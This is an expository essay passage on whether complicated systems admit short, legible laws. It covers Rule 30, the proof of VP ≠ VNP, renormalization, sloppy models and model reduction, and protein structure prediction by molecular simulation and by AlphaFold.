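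### Short laws with incompressible data

Data can also be impossible to compress even when they follow a short law. In Chibbaro and Vulpiani's example, the law is to double a number between 0 and 1, drop any whole part and repeat. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point, so 0.1101 becomes 0.101 and then 0.01. The law takes one line, but the digits of the starting number determine every later value. Two numbers that agree to 1,000 binary digits can be completely different after 1,000 steps.

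Recording 1,000 steps to ten binary digits each takes 10,000 bits. The law and a starting number of about 1,010 binary digits can reproduce the whole record. The law shortens the data almost tenfold, but the starting number usually can't be shortened. Hosni and Vulpiani cite a theorem by Per Martin-Löf that this is true of almost all starting numbers.

The same is true of chaotic systems in general, including the atmosphere and three bodies moving under gravity. Chibbaro and Vulpiani think that writers who call chaotic systems incompressible confuse the law with the history it produces. If a forecaster can't predict next month's values because nobody can measure today's precisely enough, that isn't evidence that the law is long.

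### Rule 30

Prediction can take a lot of computation even when we know both the law and the exact starting point. In 1985, the physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the term *computational irreducibility* for processes that have no faster route to their outcome than running them step by step. His favourite candidate is Rule 30, one of the 256 rules for rows of cells that Krakauer used to illustrate frozen accidents.

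Under Rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour if the cell itself and its right neighbour are both 0. Otherwise, it takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. Starting from a single 1 surrounded by 0s, the first few rows are:

| Step | Row | Middle cell |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 1 |
| 2 | 11001 | 0 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 1 |
| 5 | 11011110111 | 1 |

At step 1, for example, the middle cell and both its neighbours are 1. The cell and its right neighbour aren't both 0, so the cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value and becomes 0 at step 2.

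The middle column looks random. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports that the column's first billion values include 500,025,038 ones and show no sign of settling into a repeating pattern. Running the rule for n steps takes about n² cell updates. Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions, one of which is whether anyone can find the value of the nth middle cell with less than about n units of work. All three were still open in October 2026, according to the project page Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*.

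Some similar rules do have shortcuts. Under Rule 22, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of the three cells it looks at is 1. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that the number of 1s in row n is 2^k if n is even and 3 × 2^k if n is odd, where k is the number of 1s in the binary form of n/2, rounded down. With this formula, we can calculate that row 1,000,000 contains 128 1s without running the rule.

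Rule 30 has some order too. The cells on each diagonal parallel to the edge of the pattern eventually repeat, so a formula for one diagonal quickly gives any cell on it. But the middle column crosses onto a new diagonal at every step, and Nersissian proved that the repeating patterns get longer without limit. Working out each new formula may take as much effort as running the rule.

Failing to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists. Wolfram recalls that until the 1990s, people assumed that finding a distant digit of π required computing all the earlier ones. In 1995, Simon Plouffe found a way to compute a distant digit without them.

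Irreducibility is sometimes a reason to give up on simple theories, but it isn't a reason to prefer neural networks. If nobody can find the millionth middle cell without simulating every step, a network can't either. When a network quickly predicts what a simulation takes weeks to calculate, the process isn't irreducible at that level of accuracy. The network is using a shortcut, though a person may not be able to understand it.

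### The permanent, a proved case

For one famous calculation, there is now a proof that no shortcut of a certain kind exists. The *permanent* of a square grid of numbers takes one sentence to define: choose one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, multiply them, and add up the products for every possible choice. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works through the grid with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9. It has six possible choices:

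1·5·9 + 1·6·8 + 2·4·9 + 2·6·7 + 3·4·8 + 3·5·7 = 450

The *determinant* uses the same six products but subtracts half of them, which here gives 0. A 50 × 50 grid has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ products. A method taught in most linear algebra courses finds the determinant in roughly n³ steps, or 125,000. The best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ steps, or 10¹⁵.

In the 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no fast method like the determinant's. The conjecture concerns *arithmetic circuits*, which build up an answer by adding and multiplying and can reuse intermediate results. VP is the class of polynomial formulas that such circuits can compute in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n (the formulas' degree and number of variables must also grow no faster than that). VNP contains every sum of the form

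f(x) = Σ g(x, e), over all e in {0, 1}ᵐ

where g is in VP and m grows no faster than a power of n. The sum can have exponentially many terms, although each is easy to calculate. The permanent is in VNP, and Valiant showed that if it were in VP, the two classes would be the same.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that the classes differ, both with versions for the proof checker Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent needs at least 2 to the power c·(log n)^(4/3) steps, for some constant c. This bound eventually overtakes every fixed power of n, but very slowly. If c were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the bound would be n² for n = 256, which is only the number of entries in the grid, and it wouldn't reach n³ until n was about 134 million. The proof therefore leaves open how hard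 the permanent is for grids of a practical size.

The proof also doesn't cover every way of calculating. Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that arithmetic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary computers, which can inspect and rearrange the individual bits of a number. Neural networks aren't pure arithmetic circuits either, because they typically include steps such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

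Scientists usually need only an approximate answer, and the proof concerns exact ones. In 2001, Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a fast method for approximating the permanent when no entry is negative. It samples the products at random and very probably comes within any chosen percentage of the right answer. When the entries have mixed signs, large positive and negative products can almost cancel, so a small error in either part of the sum can be larger than the total. Nobody has a comparable general method for that case. A proof that an exact calculation is hard therefore doesn't establish whether a useful approximation is hard too.

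Researchers may produce more proofs of this kind. William Gasarch discusses one in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026). In October, OpenAI found a way to multiply two n × n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, and days later it proved that no arithmetic circuit can improve on that exponent. Gasarch had never considered that anyone might prove this. But these proofs require an exact definition of the calculation, which biologists and economists seldom have.

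### Emergence and undecidability

If working out the consequences of a law is too hard, scientists may need separate theories for large systems. The physicist Philip Anderson argued for this in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. One of his examples was the ammonia molecule, a nitrogen atom attached to three hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen flips from one side of the hydrogens to the other about 30 billion times a second, so on average the molecule has no preferred side, as the symmetry of the basic laws would suggest. But living things make sugar of one handedness, and it stays that way because a sugar molecule is too big to flip into its mirror image. A chemist needs to know about handedness, and wouldn't easily guess from the symmetrical laws that it matters.

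Mile Gu and colleagues proved part of this argument in *More Really Is Different* (2009). They considered an infinite grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, with a short pattern of forces between neighbours that repeats across the grid. They showed how to choose the forces so that the lowest-energy arrangement records the run of a computer, one row per step. Some properties of the whole grid, such as its overall magnetisation, then depend on what the computer eventually does. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can predict this for every program, so no procedure can work out the magnetisation from the forces in every case.

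This result is stronger than irreducibility, because even unlimited computing time wouldn't help. But it applies only to infinite grids, since a computer could in principle try every arrangement of the magnets on a finite one. It also rules out only a method that works for all such grids, so there may still be an easy method for the magnets that physicists actually study.

### Simpler rules at a larger scale

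In papers from 2004 and 2006, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld replied to the pessimism about irreducible systems. Scientists rarely want to know the state of every cell, so Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for simpler rules that govern groups of cells. This procedure is called *coarse-graining* and is related to renormalization in physics.

Under Rule 146, a cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. The patterns look disordered. But if we divide the row into groups of three cells, call a group "full" when all three are 1, and look only at every third step, the full groups follow a simpler rule. A group is full if and only if it and both neighbouring groups were full three steps earlier. This is Rule 128, under which any block of full groups shrinks by one group at each end until it disappears. Someone who wants to know only where the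 full groups are can skip all the intermediate steps.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarser rules for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. One of the 240 is Rule 110, which can run any computer program given the right starting row, so some questions about its long-run behaviour have no general answer. Ignoring enough detail can make even a system like that predictable. The 16 rules for which they found no coarser rule include Rule 30, its mirror image, and the versions of both with 0s and 1s swapped. They tried only small groups of cells, so larger groups might still work.

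A scientist would gain less than the count of 240 suggests. In a random row, the chance that a group and both its neighbours are full is only one in 512. The coarse version of Rule 146 is therefore almost always a row of empty groups, and it leaves out nearly everything that makes the rule look complicated. A coarser rule is useful only if it keeps the quantity that someone wants to predict. Gu and colleagues' grids show that even a quantity as natural as overall magnetisation can be out of reach, so the existence of some simple large-scale rule doesn't settle whether one exists for protein shapes or rainfall.

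### Measuring how much there is to learn

Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of what scientists mean by a complex domain, because it is highest for coin flips, which have a very simple explanation. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2008), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, proposed measuring only the information in past data that helps predict the future:

predictive information = S(past) + S(future) − S(past and future together)

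Here S is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to record the data. For ten past coin flips and ten future ones, the predictive information is 10 + 10 − 20 = 0. For a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 but might start with either, each entropy is 1 bit, so the predictive information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. That bit is whether the sequence started with 0 or 1, which determines the rest of it.

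Bialek and colleagues tested the idea on three simulated chains of a billion magnets, each pointing up or down. In the first, every magnet influenced its neighbour with the same strength, and the predictive information stayed constant as they looked at longer stretches. In the second, the strength changed at random every 400,000 magnets, and the predictive information grew logarithmically, because a longer stretch gave a better estimate of the current strength. In the third, distant magnets also influenced one another, with random strengths that tended to weaken with distance. The predictive information then grew as a power of the stretch's length, because longer stretches kept revealing weaker influences.

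In general, if a model with K adjustable parameters can describe the data, the predictive information from N observations grows as (K/2)·log N. The error in each estimated parameter shrinks as 1/√N, and stating a number to that precision takes ½·log N. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo apply the same penalty for each fitted number in a formula. If the predictive information instead grows as a power of N, no finite set of parameters is enough. Observing such growth would be direct evidence against a theory with a few constants, without a search through candidate formulas.

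Measuring this on real data is difficult. Bialek and colleagues estimated entropy by counting how often each short sequence occurred. Two symbols can form about 34 million sequences of length 25, which a billion observations can cover. Proteins use 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 1.28 billion possible sequences of only seven amino acids, and most proteins are far longer.

The two kinds of growth can also look alike. The table compares a model with 20 parameters and a power law with an exponent of 0.1, scaled to match at 1,000 observations:

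| Observations | 20 parameters (bits) | Power law (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 149 | 140 |
| 1 million | 199 | 199 |
| 1 trillion | 399 | 792 |

With a million observations, a researcher would have to measure predictive information to within a few per cent to tell these apart. A neural network could help by estimating how much easier the next symbol is to predict when the network is given more of the past. But if its predictions stopped improving, the cause might be the network rather than the data.

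Even a perfect measurement might mislead someone looking for a law. The middle column of Rule 30 passes standard tests of randomness, so counting its short sequences would suggest that there is almost nothing to learn, even though a one-line rule produces every value. Power-law growth doesn't rule out a legible theory either. Bialek and colleagues built their third chain in a way that is easy to understand, using random influences that tend to weaken with distance. But predicting the chain as well as possible takes an unlimited number of parameters, because each influence has its own strength.

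## Why many complicated systems still have simple descriptions

An engineer can calculate how water flows through a pipe from the water's density and viscosity, without knowing anything about its molecules. The same two properties determine how other liquids flow over distances much larger than a molecule, even though their molecules are very different (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015, *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*). Physicists call a theory like this an *effective theory*. It holds at one scale, or in one regime, because most finer details don't matter there. The explanation of why they don't matter is the best theoretical reason to expect short laws in complicated systems.

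### Renormalization

The explanation relies on *renormalization*, a procedure related to coarse-graining. A physicist averages over the smallest details of a system, rescales what remains to restore the original spacing, works out how the strength of each interaction has changed, and then repeats these steps.

Freeborn (2024), in *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning*, uses an example that the physicist Leo Kadanoff introduced in 1966. It is a long row of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, whose neighbours tend to agree. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to e^(J·A), where A is the number of neighbouring pairs that agree minus the number that disagree. J is the *coupling*, the strength of the tendency to agree. To coarsen the row, we ignore every second magnet and add up the probabilities of its two possible states. The remaining magnets then follow exactly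 the same kind of rule, with a new coupling:

J′ = ½·ln(cosh 2J)

If J starts at 1, it falls to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01 over four steps. Magnets 16 places apart therefore have almost no influence on each other.

Most systems have many couplings, and a step changes all of them at once. But there are often special values at which a further step changes nothing. Close to these values, physicists can find combinations of the couplings that each change by a fixed factor:

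u′ = b^y·u

Here u is how far one combination is from its special value, b is the factor by which each step zooms out, and y is a number that depends on the combination. If b is 2 and y is −2, each step divides u by four. Ten steps divide u by 4¹⁰, or about a million, while zooming out only about a thousandfold, roughly from the spacing between atoms to 0.0003 millimetres.

The table gives some values for the two-dimensional *Ising model*, which arranges the same kind of magnets in a flat grid. The critical temperature is the one above which the grid loses its overall magnetisation. The negative values of y fit simulations in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013).

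| Quantity | y | Change after ten doublings of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field | 15/8 | Grows about 440,000-fold |
| Distance from the critical temperature | 1 | Grows about 1,000-fold |
| Some finer details of the couplings | −2 | Shrink about a millionfold |
| Other finer details | −4 | Shrink about a trillionfold |

Physicists call a quantity *relevant* if its y is positive and *irrelevant* if its y is negative. A few have a y of zero and, to a first approximation, neither grow nor shrink. The grid could have hundreds of different couplings between near and distant magnets, but describing it from far enough away would require little more than the temperature and the field.

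This also explains why very different materials can behave alike. Carbon dioxide has a critical point at 31°C and about 73 times atmospheric pressure, where its liquid and vapour become identical. Just below that temperature, the difference between the liquid and vapour densities is roughly proportional to the distance from the critical temperature raised to the power 0.33. In a magnet whose atoms can point only up or down, the magnetisation shrinks with the same power as the magnet approaches its own critical temperature. In both cases, getting ten times closer cuts the quantity by a little more than half. The differences between carbon dioxide molecules and magnetic atoms are irrelevant in the technical sense, so they don't change the power. Physicists call this agreement *universality*.

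An extremely simple model can be accurate without being realistic, as long as it has the same relevant quantities as the real system. *There's Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2023) gives the example of the onset of turbulence in certain flows, which minimal models predict quantitatively.

Particle physicists also use effective theories. In the 1930s, Enrico Fermi proposed a theory of radioactive decay in which the particles interact at a single point. They actually exchange another particle, the W boson, which nobody detected until 1983. Because the W boson is so heavy, the exchange makes little difference at low energies, and Fermi could write down an accurate theory without knowing about it. In the decay of a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, the error is of the order of (muon mass/W mass)², or about two parts in a million.

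### Sloppy models

Renormalization replaces many magnets with fewer. *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes this simplification from another, in which a system's overall behaviour depends on only a few combinations of its parameters. Researchers call a model *sloppy* if its predictions depend strongly on a few such combinations and very little on the rest.

For example, suppose someone measures the total amount left of three decaying substances:

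y(t) = e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t) + e^(−θ₃t)

If the decay rates are 1, 1.2 and 1.4, the total at time 1 is about 0.92. If they are 0.98, 1.31 and 1.31, the totals at times 1, 2 and 3 all change by less than 0.001. The effects of the changes in the rates nearly cancel, so only very precise measurements could show that the second and third substances decay at different rates.

The *Fisher information matrix* measures how well data fix each combination of parameters. If every measurement has an error of the same size, which we can take as 1, the entry for parameters i and j is:

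gᵢⱼ = Σ (∂y/∂θᵢ)·(∂y/∂θⱼ), summed over the measurements

Each derivative is how fast the prediction changes as that parameter changes. The matrix has one eigenvalue for each of several independent combinations of parameters, and the uncertainty in a combination is proportional to 1 divided by the square root of its eigenvalue. These are the results for the three substances, measured at times 1, 2 and 3:

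| Combination of decay rates | Eigenvalue | Relative uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Best determined | 0.44 | 1 |
| Second | 0.0035 | 11 |
| Worst determined | 0.0000035 | 350 |

The best-determined combination is roughly an average of the rates. Researchers call combinations like this *stiff*, and the poorly determined ones sloppy.

*Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) examines 17 published models of biological systems for this pattern, including models of body clocks, metabolism and cell division. The models had about ten to more than 200 parameters. All 17 were sloppy, and in all but one the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. The eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no clear gap between the parameter combinations that matter and those that don't.

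One of the 17 models describes how growth factors send signals inside rat cells. It has 48 parameters, fitted to only 68 data points, and the plausible values of each parameter spanned more than a factor of 50. Even so, the model gave a precise prediction of how the activity of a protein called Erk would change over time if a drug blocked part of the network. Experiments confirmed some of the model's other predictions.

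Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated that to predict Erk as precisely by measuring parameters one at a time, biologists would have to measure all 24 that affect the prediction to within about 25%. If they did this for 23 of them but knew the other only to within a factor of 1,000, the prediction would usually be useless. The original experiments worked better because they measured the behaviour of the whole network, which fixed the stiff combinations of parameters.

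This result helps explain how whole-cell simulations might predict well even though thousands of their parameters are uncertain. But Gelens and colleagues caution that sloppiness makes a good fit weaker evidence that a model has the right mechanism. If the predictions hardly change when a reaction becomes a thousand times faster, biologists can learn little about that reaction from correct predictions.

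### How coarse observation produces the pattern

Machta and colleagues showed that models in physics become sloppy when people observe them coarsely. They first studied particles that hop at random along a line. At each step, a particle can stay put or move up to three places in either direction, so the model has seven parameters, one for each possibility.

Suppose one particle moves one place at every step, while another stays put 75% of the time and otherwise jumps two places. Both are equally likely to move left or right, so their average movement is zero, and both have a variance of 1 per step. After one step, the first particle has no chance of being at its starting point and the second has a 75% chance. After 100 steps, the chances are 7.96% and 7.99%.

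Machta and colleagues found the same loss of detail in the Fisher information matrix. After one step, all seven eigenvalues were equal, because the positions of many particles revealed each probability separately. After several steps, the best-determined combinations of these probabilities were those that control the total number of particles, their average drift and how fast they spread out. These are the three quantities in the standard diffusion equation. The other combinations describe finer features of the distribution, such as its asymmetry. At late times, waiting 100 times as long makes the ratio between each eigenvalue and the next smaller one 100 times larger.

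The researchers then simulated an Ising model with 13 parameters on a 64 × 64 grid at its critical temperature. They repeatedly hid half of the remaining magnets and calculated how much the visible ones revealed about the original parameters. The parameter combinations corresponding to temperature and magnetic field stayed almost as easy to measure. The others became harder to measure with each step, at rates consistent with renormalization.

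These calculations explain why a chemist can predict how ink spreads through water without knowing the bond angle of a water molecule, and why the chemist couldn't work out that angle by watching the ink.

### Removing parameters

A sloppy model should contain a simpler one, but deleting the parameters with the smallest eigenvalues doesn't usually produce it. Each sloppy combination tends to involve many parameters. The eigenvalues also depend on the units, so changing a rate from hertz to kilohertz changes them without affecting any prediction.

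*Model Reduction by Manifold Boundaries* (Transtrum and Qiu, 2014) avoids these problems by considering all the predictions a model can make. If a model predicts three measurements, each setting of its parameters gives a point in three-dimensional space, and varying the parameters traces out a curve, surface or solid. For a sloppy model, this shape is like a ribbon, long in some directions and extremely thin in others. Its edges are where parameters have reached an extreme, usually zero or infinity.

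The method first uses the Fisher information matrix to find the sloppiest combination of parameters. It then follows the straightest path across the ribbon in that direction until it reaches an edge. The researchers write out the model's equations in the limit that corresponds to this edge, which removes one parameter, and refit the shorter model to the original's predictions. They repeat this until removing another parameter would make the predictions noticeably worse.

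For decaying substances, the edges have simple meanings. A decay rate can be zero, so that the substance does not decay during the experiment, or so high that the substance is gone before the first measurement. Two rates can also be equal, so that the two substances behave as one.

A common formula for the rate of a reaction between proteins A and B is k·A·B/(K + A). When K is much larger than A, this is nearly (k/K)·A·B. With A = 10 and B = 1, the formula gives 0.990 if k = 100 and K = 1,000, and 0.999 if k and K are both ten times larger. Data in this range can determine the ratio k/K but not k and K separately, so the shorter model keeps only the ratio.

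Transtrum and Qiu applied the method to the growth-factor model:

| | Original model | Reduced model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 48 | 12 |
| Independent differential equations | 15 | 6 |

The reduced model could fit the same data and make the same predictions. One of its 12 parameters gives the influence that a protein called C3G has on Erk. In the cell this influence passes through three other proteins, but the reduced model treats it as direct. The parameter equals four of the original constants multiplied together and divided by three others. A biologist can therefore work out that a drug halving one of those four constants should halve C3G's influence on Erk. *Manifold boundaries give "gray-box" approximations of complex models* (2016) calls such models "gray boxes" because they are simpler than the full mechanism but stay connected to it.

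Six equations with 12 parameters aren't a compact law, but a trained person could follow them much more easily than the original model. This is good evidence that a theory can sometimes be made more legible with almost no loss of accuracy. But that accuracy is judged against the original model, and a large network trained on more data might predict the cell better than either.

The method doesn't always work. Transtrum and Qiu give the example of fitting polynomials whose squared coefficients must add up to less than 1. The possible predictions form an ellipsoid that is thin in some directions but has no corners to follow towards a simpler model. Freeborn also points out that removing whichever combination matters least at each step doesn't guarantee the best short model overall. In the cases Transtrum and Qiu checked, however, several starting points led to the same reduced model.

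### When details still matter

Whether a complicated system has a simple description depends on what someone wants to predict. Before reducing a model, researchers have to decide which behaviours it should preserve, as *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems* (2015) notes. Machta and colleagues' particles had no simple description after one step, and Gutenkunst and colleagues expect sloppiness to disappear if experiments measure each parameter separately. A doctor may need only a few parameters to predict a patient's blood pressure, but almost all of them to predict which of 100 mutations will cause a disease.

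A model can also be sloppy because its output is smooth, rather than because of a hidden law. Transtrum and colleagues explain that fixing a smooth curve at a few times leaves little room for it to vary in between. Many flexible models therefore have only a few parameter combinations that matter, and Machta and colleagues show the same pattern of eigenvalues in a neural network. A few stiff combinations may be enough for a network to predict well, but that doesn't mean anyone can interpret them.

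Transtrum and Qiu's method also needs a model to start from, so it can't find the missing theory in a domain where nobody has written down a good one. If the original model leaves out an important reaction, so will the shorter version. Philosophers have raised a similar objection to renormalization. *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory* (2018) quotes Laura Ruetsche's argument that renormalization results are reassuring only to the extent that physicists have considered a wide enough range of theories. *Renormalization for Philosophers* (2014) accepts that no single version of the procedure proves that every possible theory becomes simple at low energies, but argues that the different versions fit together well.

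An approach called *computational mechanics* starts from data instead. It treats two histories as the same state if they lead to the same predictions. Suppose a sequence of 0s and 1s is random except that a 1 never follows another 1. A forecaster then needs to know only whether the last symbol was 0 or 1, so the process has two states, however long the record. Crutchfield, James and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding and Designing Complex Systems*, report that the approach has led to a new theory of structure in disordered materials. They also warn that general frameworks for finding simple models often do badly when people apply them to experiments.

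Freeborn describes sloppiness as an assumption that a system contains redundancy, which lets a shorter model represent it. Some researchers argue that sloppiness explains why science succeeds at all. But it's hard to know how common sloppy systems are, because scientists tend to publish models of systems they have managed to model. Gutenkunst and colleagues took most of their 17 models from a database of published models, so finding that all 17 were sloppy doesn't show that a system nobody has modelled would also be sloppy.

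The argument for simple descriptions is strongest when a large gap separates the scale of the details from the scale of the observations. Machta and colleagues say that many fields outside physics have no such gap, so researchers can't simplify their models in the same systematic way. For instance, air contains eddies of almost every size, so a weather model has no clear gap in scale between the motion it simulates and the motion it leaves out. Renormalization also usually relies on a system looking similar from place to place or from scale to scale. Networks of reactions in cells are more irregular, and each protein may do a different job.

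A protein is a chain of amino acids whose order matters, so averaging over neighbouring amino acids would erase much of what determines its shape. Averaging over a small region of a grid of magnets loses little, because the grid looks much the same if we swap two of them. In sickle-cell disease, a change to one of the 146 amino acids in a chain of haemoglobin makes the molecules stick together in long fibres. The chain has some redundancy, since many other changes to it have little effect. But which changes matter depends on where they are in the chain, so we can't describe a protein with two numbers like density and viscosity.

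## Protein structure: simulated physics and learned prediction

The physical laws that govern protein folding may still be short. The main evidence comes from experiments that the biochemist Christian Anfinsen ran around 1960 on ribonuclease, an enzyme with 124 amino acids. He used chemicals to unfold the enzyme and cut the four links between sulphur atoms that help hold it in shape. When he removed the chemicals, the enzyme folded again and recovered nearly all its activity. The eight sulphur atoms in those links can pair in 105 ways, so random pairing would have restored only about 1% of the activity.

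Anfinsen concluded that a protein's amino acid sequence determines its shape, and that the protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy. Free energy combines the energy of the atoms with a term for how many arrangements are available to them. If so, anyone who could calculate the free energy of every shape could predict a protein's structure from its sequence.

### An energy formula and a very long calculation

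An exact quantum calculation for a protein in water is far out of reach. Researchers instead use a *force field*, a hand-written formula that gives the energy of a set of atoms from their positions. A typical one is:

energy = Σ k₁(r − r₀)² + Σ k₂(θ − θ₀)² + Σ k₃[1 + cos(nφ − δ)] + Σ {4ε[(σ/d)¹² − (σ/d)⁶] + C·q₁q₂/d}

The first sum treats each chemical bond as a spring with a preferred length, r₀. The second does the same for the angles between neighbouring bonds, and the third gives the energy of twisting part of the molecule around a bond. The last sum covers pairs of unbonded atoms. Two such atoms a distance d apart attract each other weakly, repel each other strongly if they get too close, and also attract or repel according to their electric charges, q₁ and q₂. Leaving the charges aside, a pair's energy at the best distance is ε lower than when the atoms are far apart, while at 0.9σ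 it is 6.6ε higher.

A chemist can read every term of this formula, but its hundreds of constants come from fitting measurements and quantum calculations on small molecules. Small errors in these constants matter because a folded protein usually has a free energy only 5 to 15 kilocalories per mole below that of the unfolded chain, roughly what a few hydrogen bonds contribute. *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (Mehta, 2026) uses published simulations of ubiquitin, a very stable protein with 76 amino acids, at 27°C. The protein kept its shape with five force fields but largely unfolded with a sixth, so the law is known only roughly.

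Working out what the law implies is harder still. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take three positions, the chain would have 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, far too many to compare. Researchers therefore simulate the motion. A program calculates the force on every atom, moves each one a tiny distance, and repeats. Because some bonds vibrate about once every ten femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), each step can cover only about two femtoseconds. Simulating one millisecond takes 500 billion steps, each involving thousands of atoms, most of them in the surrounding water. A computer that simulated 100 nanoseconds a day, a fast rate in 2010, would have needed 27 years to simulate that millisecond.

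D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, built a computer called Anton with chips designed for this one calculation. It could simulate more than ten microseconds a day. In *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (2011), Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues used Anton to simulate 12 small proteins with a single force field. The last column of the table gives the typical distance between an atom's position in the simulated folded shape and its position in the experimental structure. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

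| Protein | Amino acids | Simulated time (microseconds) | Error (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chignolin (a variant) | 10 | 106 | 1.0 |
| Trp-cage | 20 | 208 | 1.4 |
| BBA | 28 | 325 | 1.6 |
| Villin | 35 | 125 | 1.3 |
| WW domain | 35 | 1,137 | 1.2 |
| NTL9 | 39 | 2,936 | 0.5 |
| BBL | 47 | 429 | 4.8 |
| Protein B | 47 | 104 | 3.3 |
| Homeodomain | 52 | 327 | 3.6 |
| Protein G | 56 | 1,154 | 1.2 |
| α3D | 73 | 707 | 3.1 |
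| λ-repressor | 80 | 643 | 1.8 |

All 12 proteins folded and unfolded repeatedly in the simulations, and eight came within 2 Å of the experimental structure. Most of the 12 folded along one main route, in which the parts that already tended to form in the unfolded chain appeared first.

This strongly supports Anfinsen's hypothesis and the force field. But Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues chose these proteins because they fold within microseconds. Many proteins have several hundred amino acids and take milliseconds, seconds or longer to fold. Protein folding therefore looks like a domain with a short, legible law whose consequences take too much computation to work out, although the law's constants still need refining.

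### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in a prediction contest in 2020, relies mainly on information from evolution rather than simulating folding. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 20 touches a negatively charged one at position 85. A mutation that reverses the first charge would push the two apart, so it is more likely to survive if the second charge also reverses. Across thousands of species, the two positions will tend to change together. Lee and Porter (2026) write in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* that about 98% of the pairs that evolve together in this way are close in space.

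The prediction has five steps:

1. The program searches databases for related sequences and lines them up, so that corresponding amino acids share a column. It can also look up known structures of related proteins.
2. It sets up two tables. One has a row for each related sequence. The other has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the target protein, which will come to represent how the two sit relative to each other.
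3. A network of 48 blocks, called the Evoformer, updates both tables and passes information between them. Some of the updates compare three amino acids at a time, because if A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be far from C.
4. A second network treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece and moves and turns the pieces until they fit the pair table. It also estimates how accurate each part of the result is.
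5. The program feeds its answer back to the start and repeats the process, usually three times.

The designers built some geometry into the network, but its 93 million parameters were learned, mostly from structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental results. An ordinary force field can then separate atoms that are too close together, but this barely changes the accuracy.

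The contest was CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, held every two years since 1994. Competitors receive the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have determined, or will soon determine, but haven't yet published. In the 14th round, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best group, as Jumper, Evans and colleagues reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021).

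The runner-up also used neural networks, so that gap doesn't measure the accuracy lost by using a legible theory. A direct comparison with the force field isn't possible for most of these proteins, because simulating their folding would take too much computing. Prediction takes far less. Mehta ran AlphaFold 2's network on ubiquitin in about ten seconds on a laptop, using a reduced set of related sequences and 32 repeats. D. E. Shaw Research simulated 6.7 milliseconds of motion at 117°C to watch ubiquitin fold and unfold.

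### From single proteins to drugs and antibodies

AlphaFold 3 followed in 2024. It starts from randomly placed atoms and removes the randomness in stages, a method called diffusion that image generators also use. It can predict the structure of a protein together with molecules attached to it, including DNA, RNA or a drug. Biologists call this joint prediction *co-folding* and a small attached molecule a *ligand*.

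The older way to place a ligand is *docking*, in which a program tries many positions in the protein's pocket and scores each one with a simplified energy formula. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) reports results on one standard benchmark where the programs were given the pocket's location. The docking program AutoDock Vina placed about 60% of ligands within 2 Å of the right position, and AlphaFold 3 placed more than 93%.

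Predictions of single-protein structures have little room left to improve. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 16th CASP, held in 2024. Accuracy for single proteins had hardly changed since 2022, probably because most predictions were already as close to experiment as experimental error allows. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that, for every target, at least one group predicted the correct fold. AlphaFold 3 was modestly better than AlphaFold 2, but *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* found that this advantage disappeared for complexes of several proteins when AlphaFold 2 generated a very large number of candidates.

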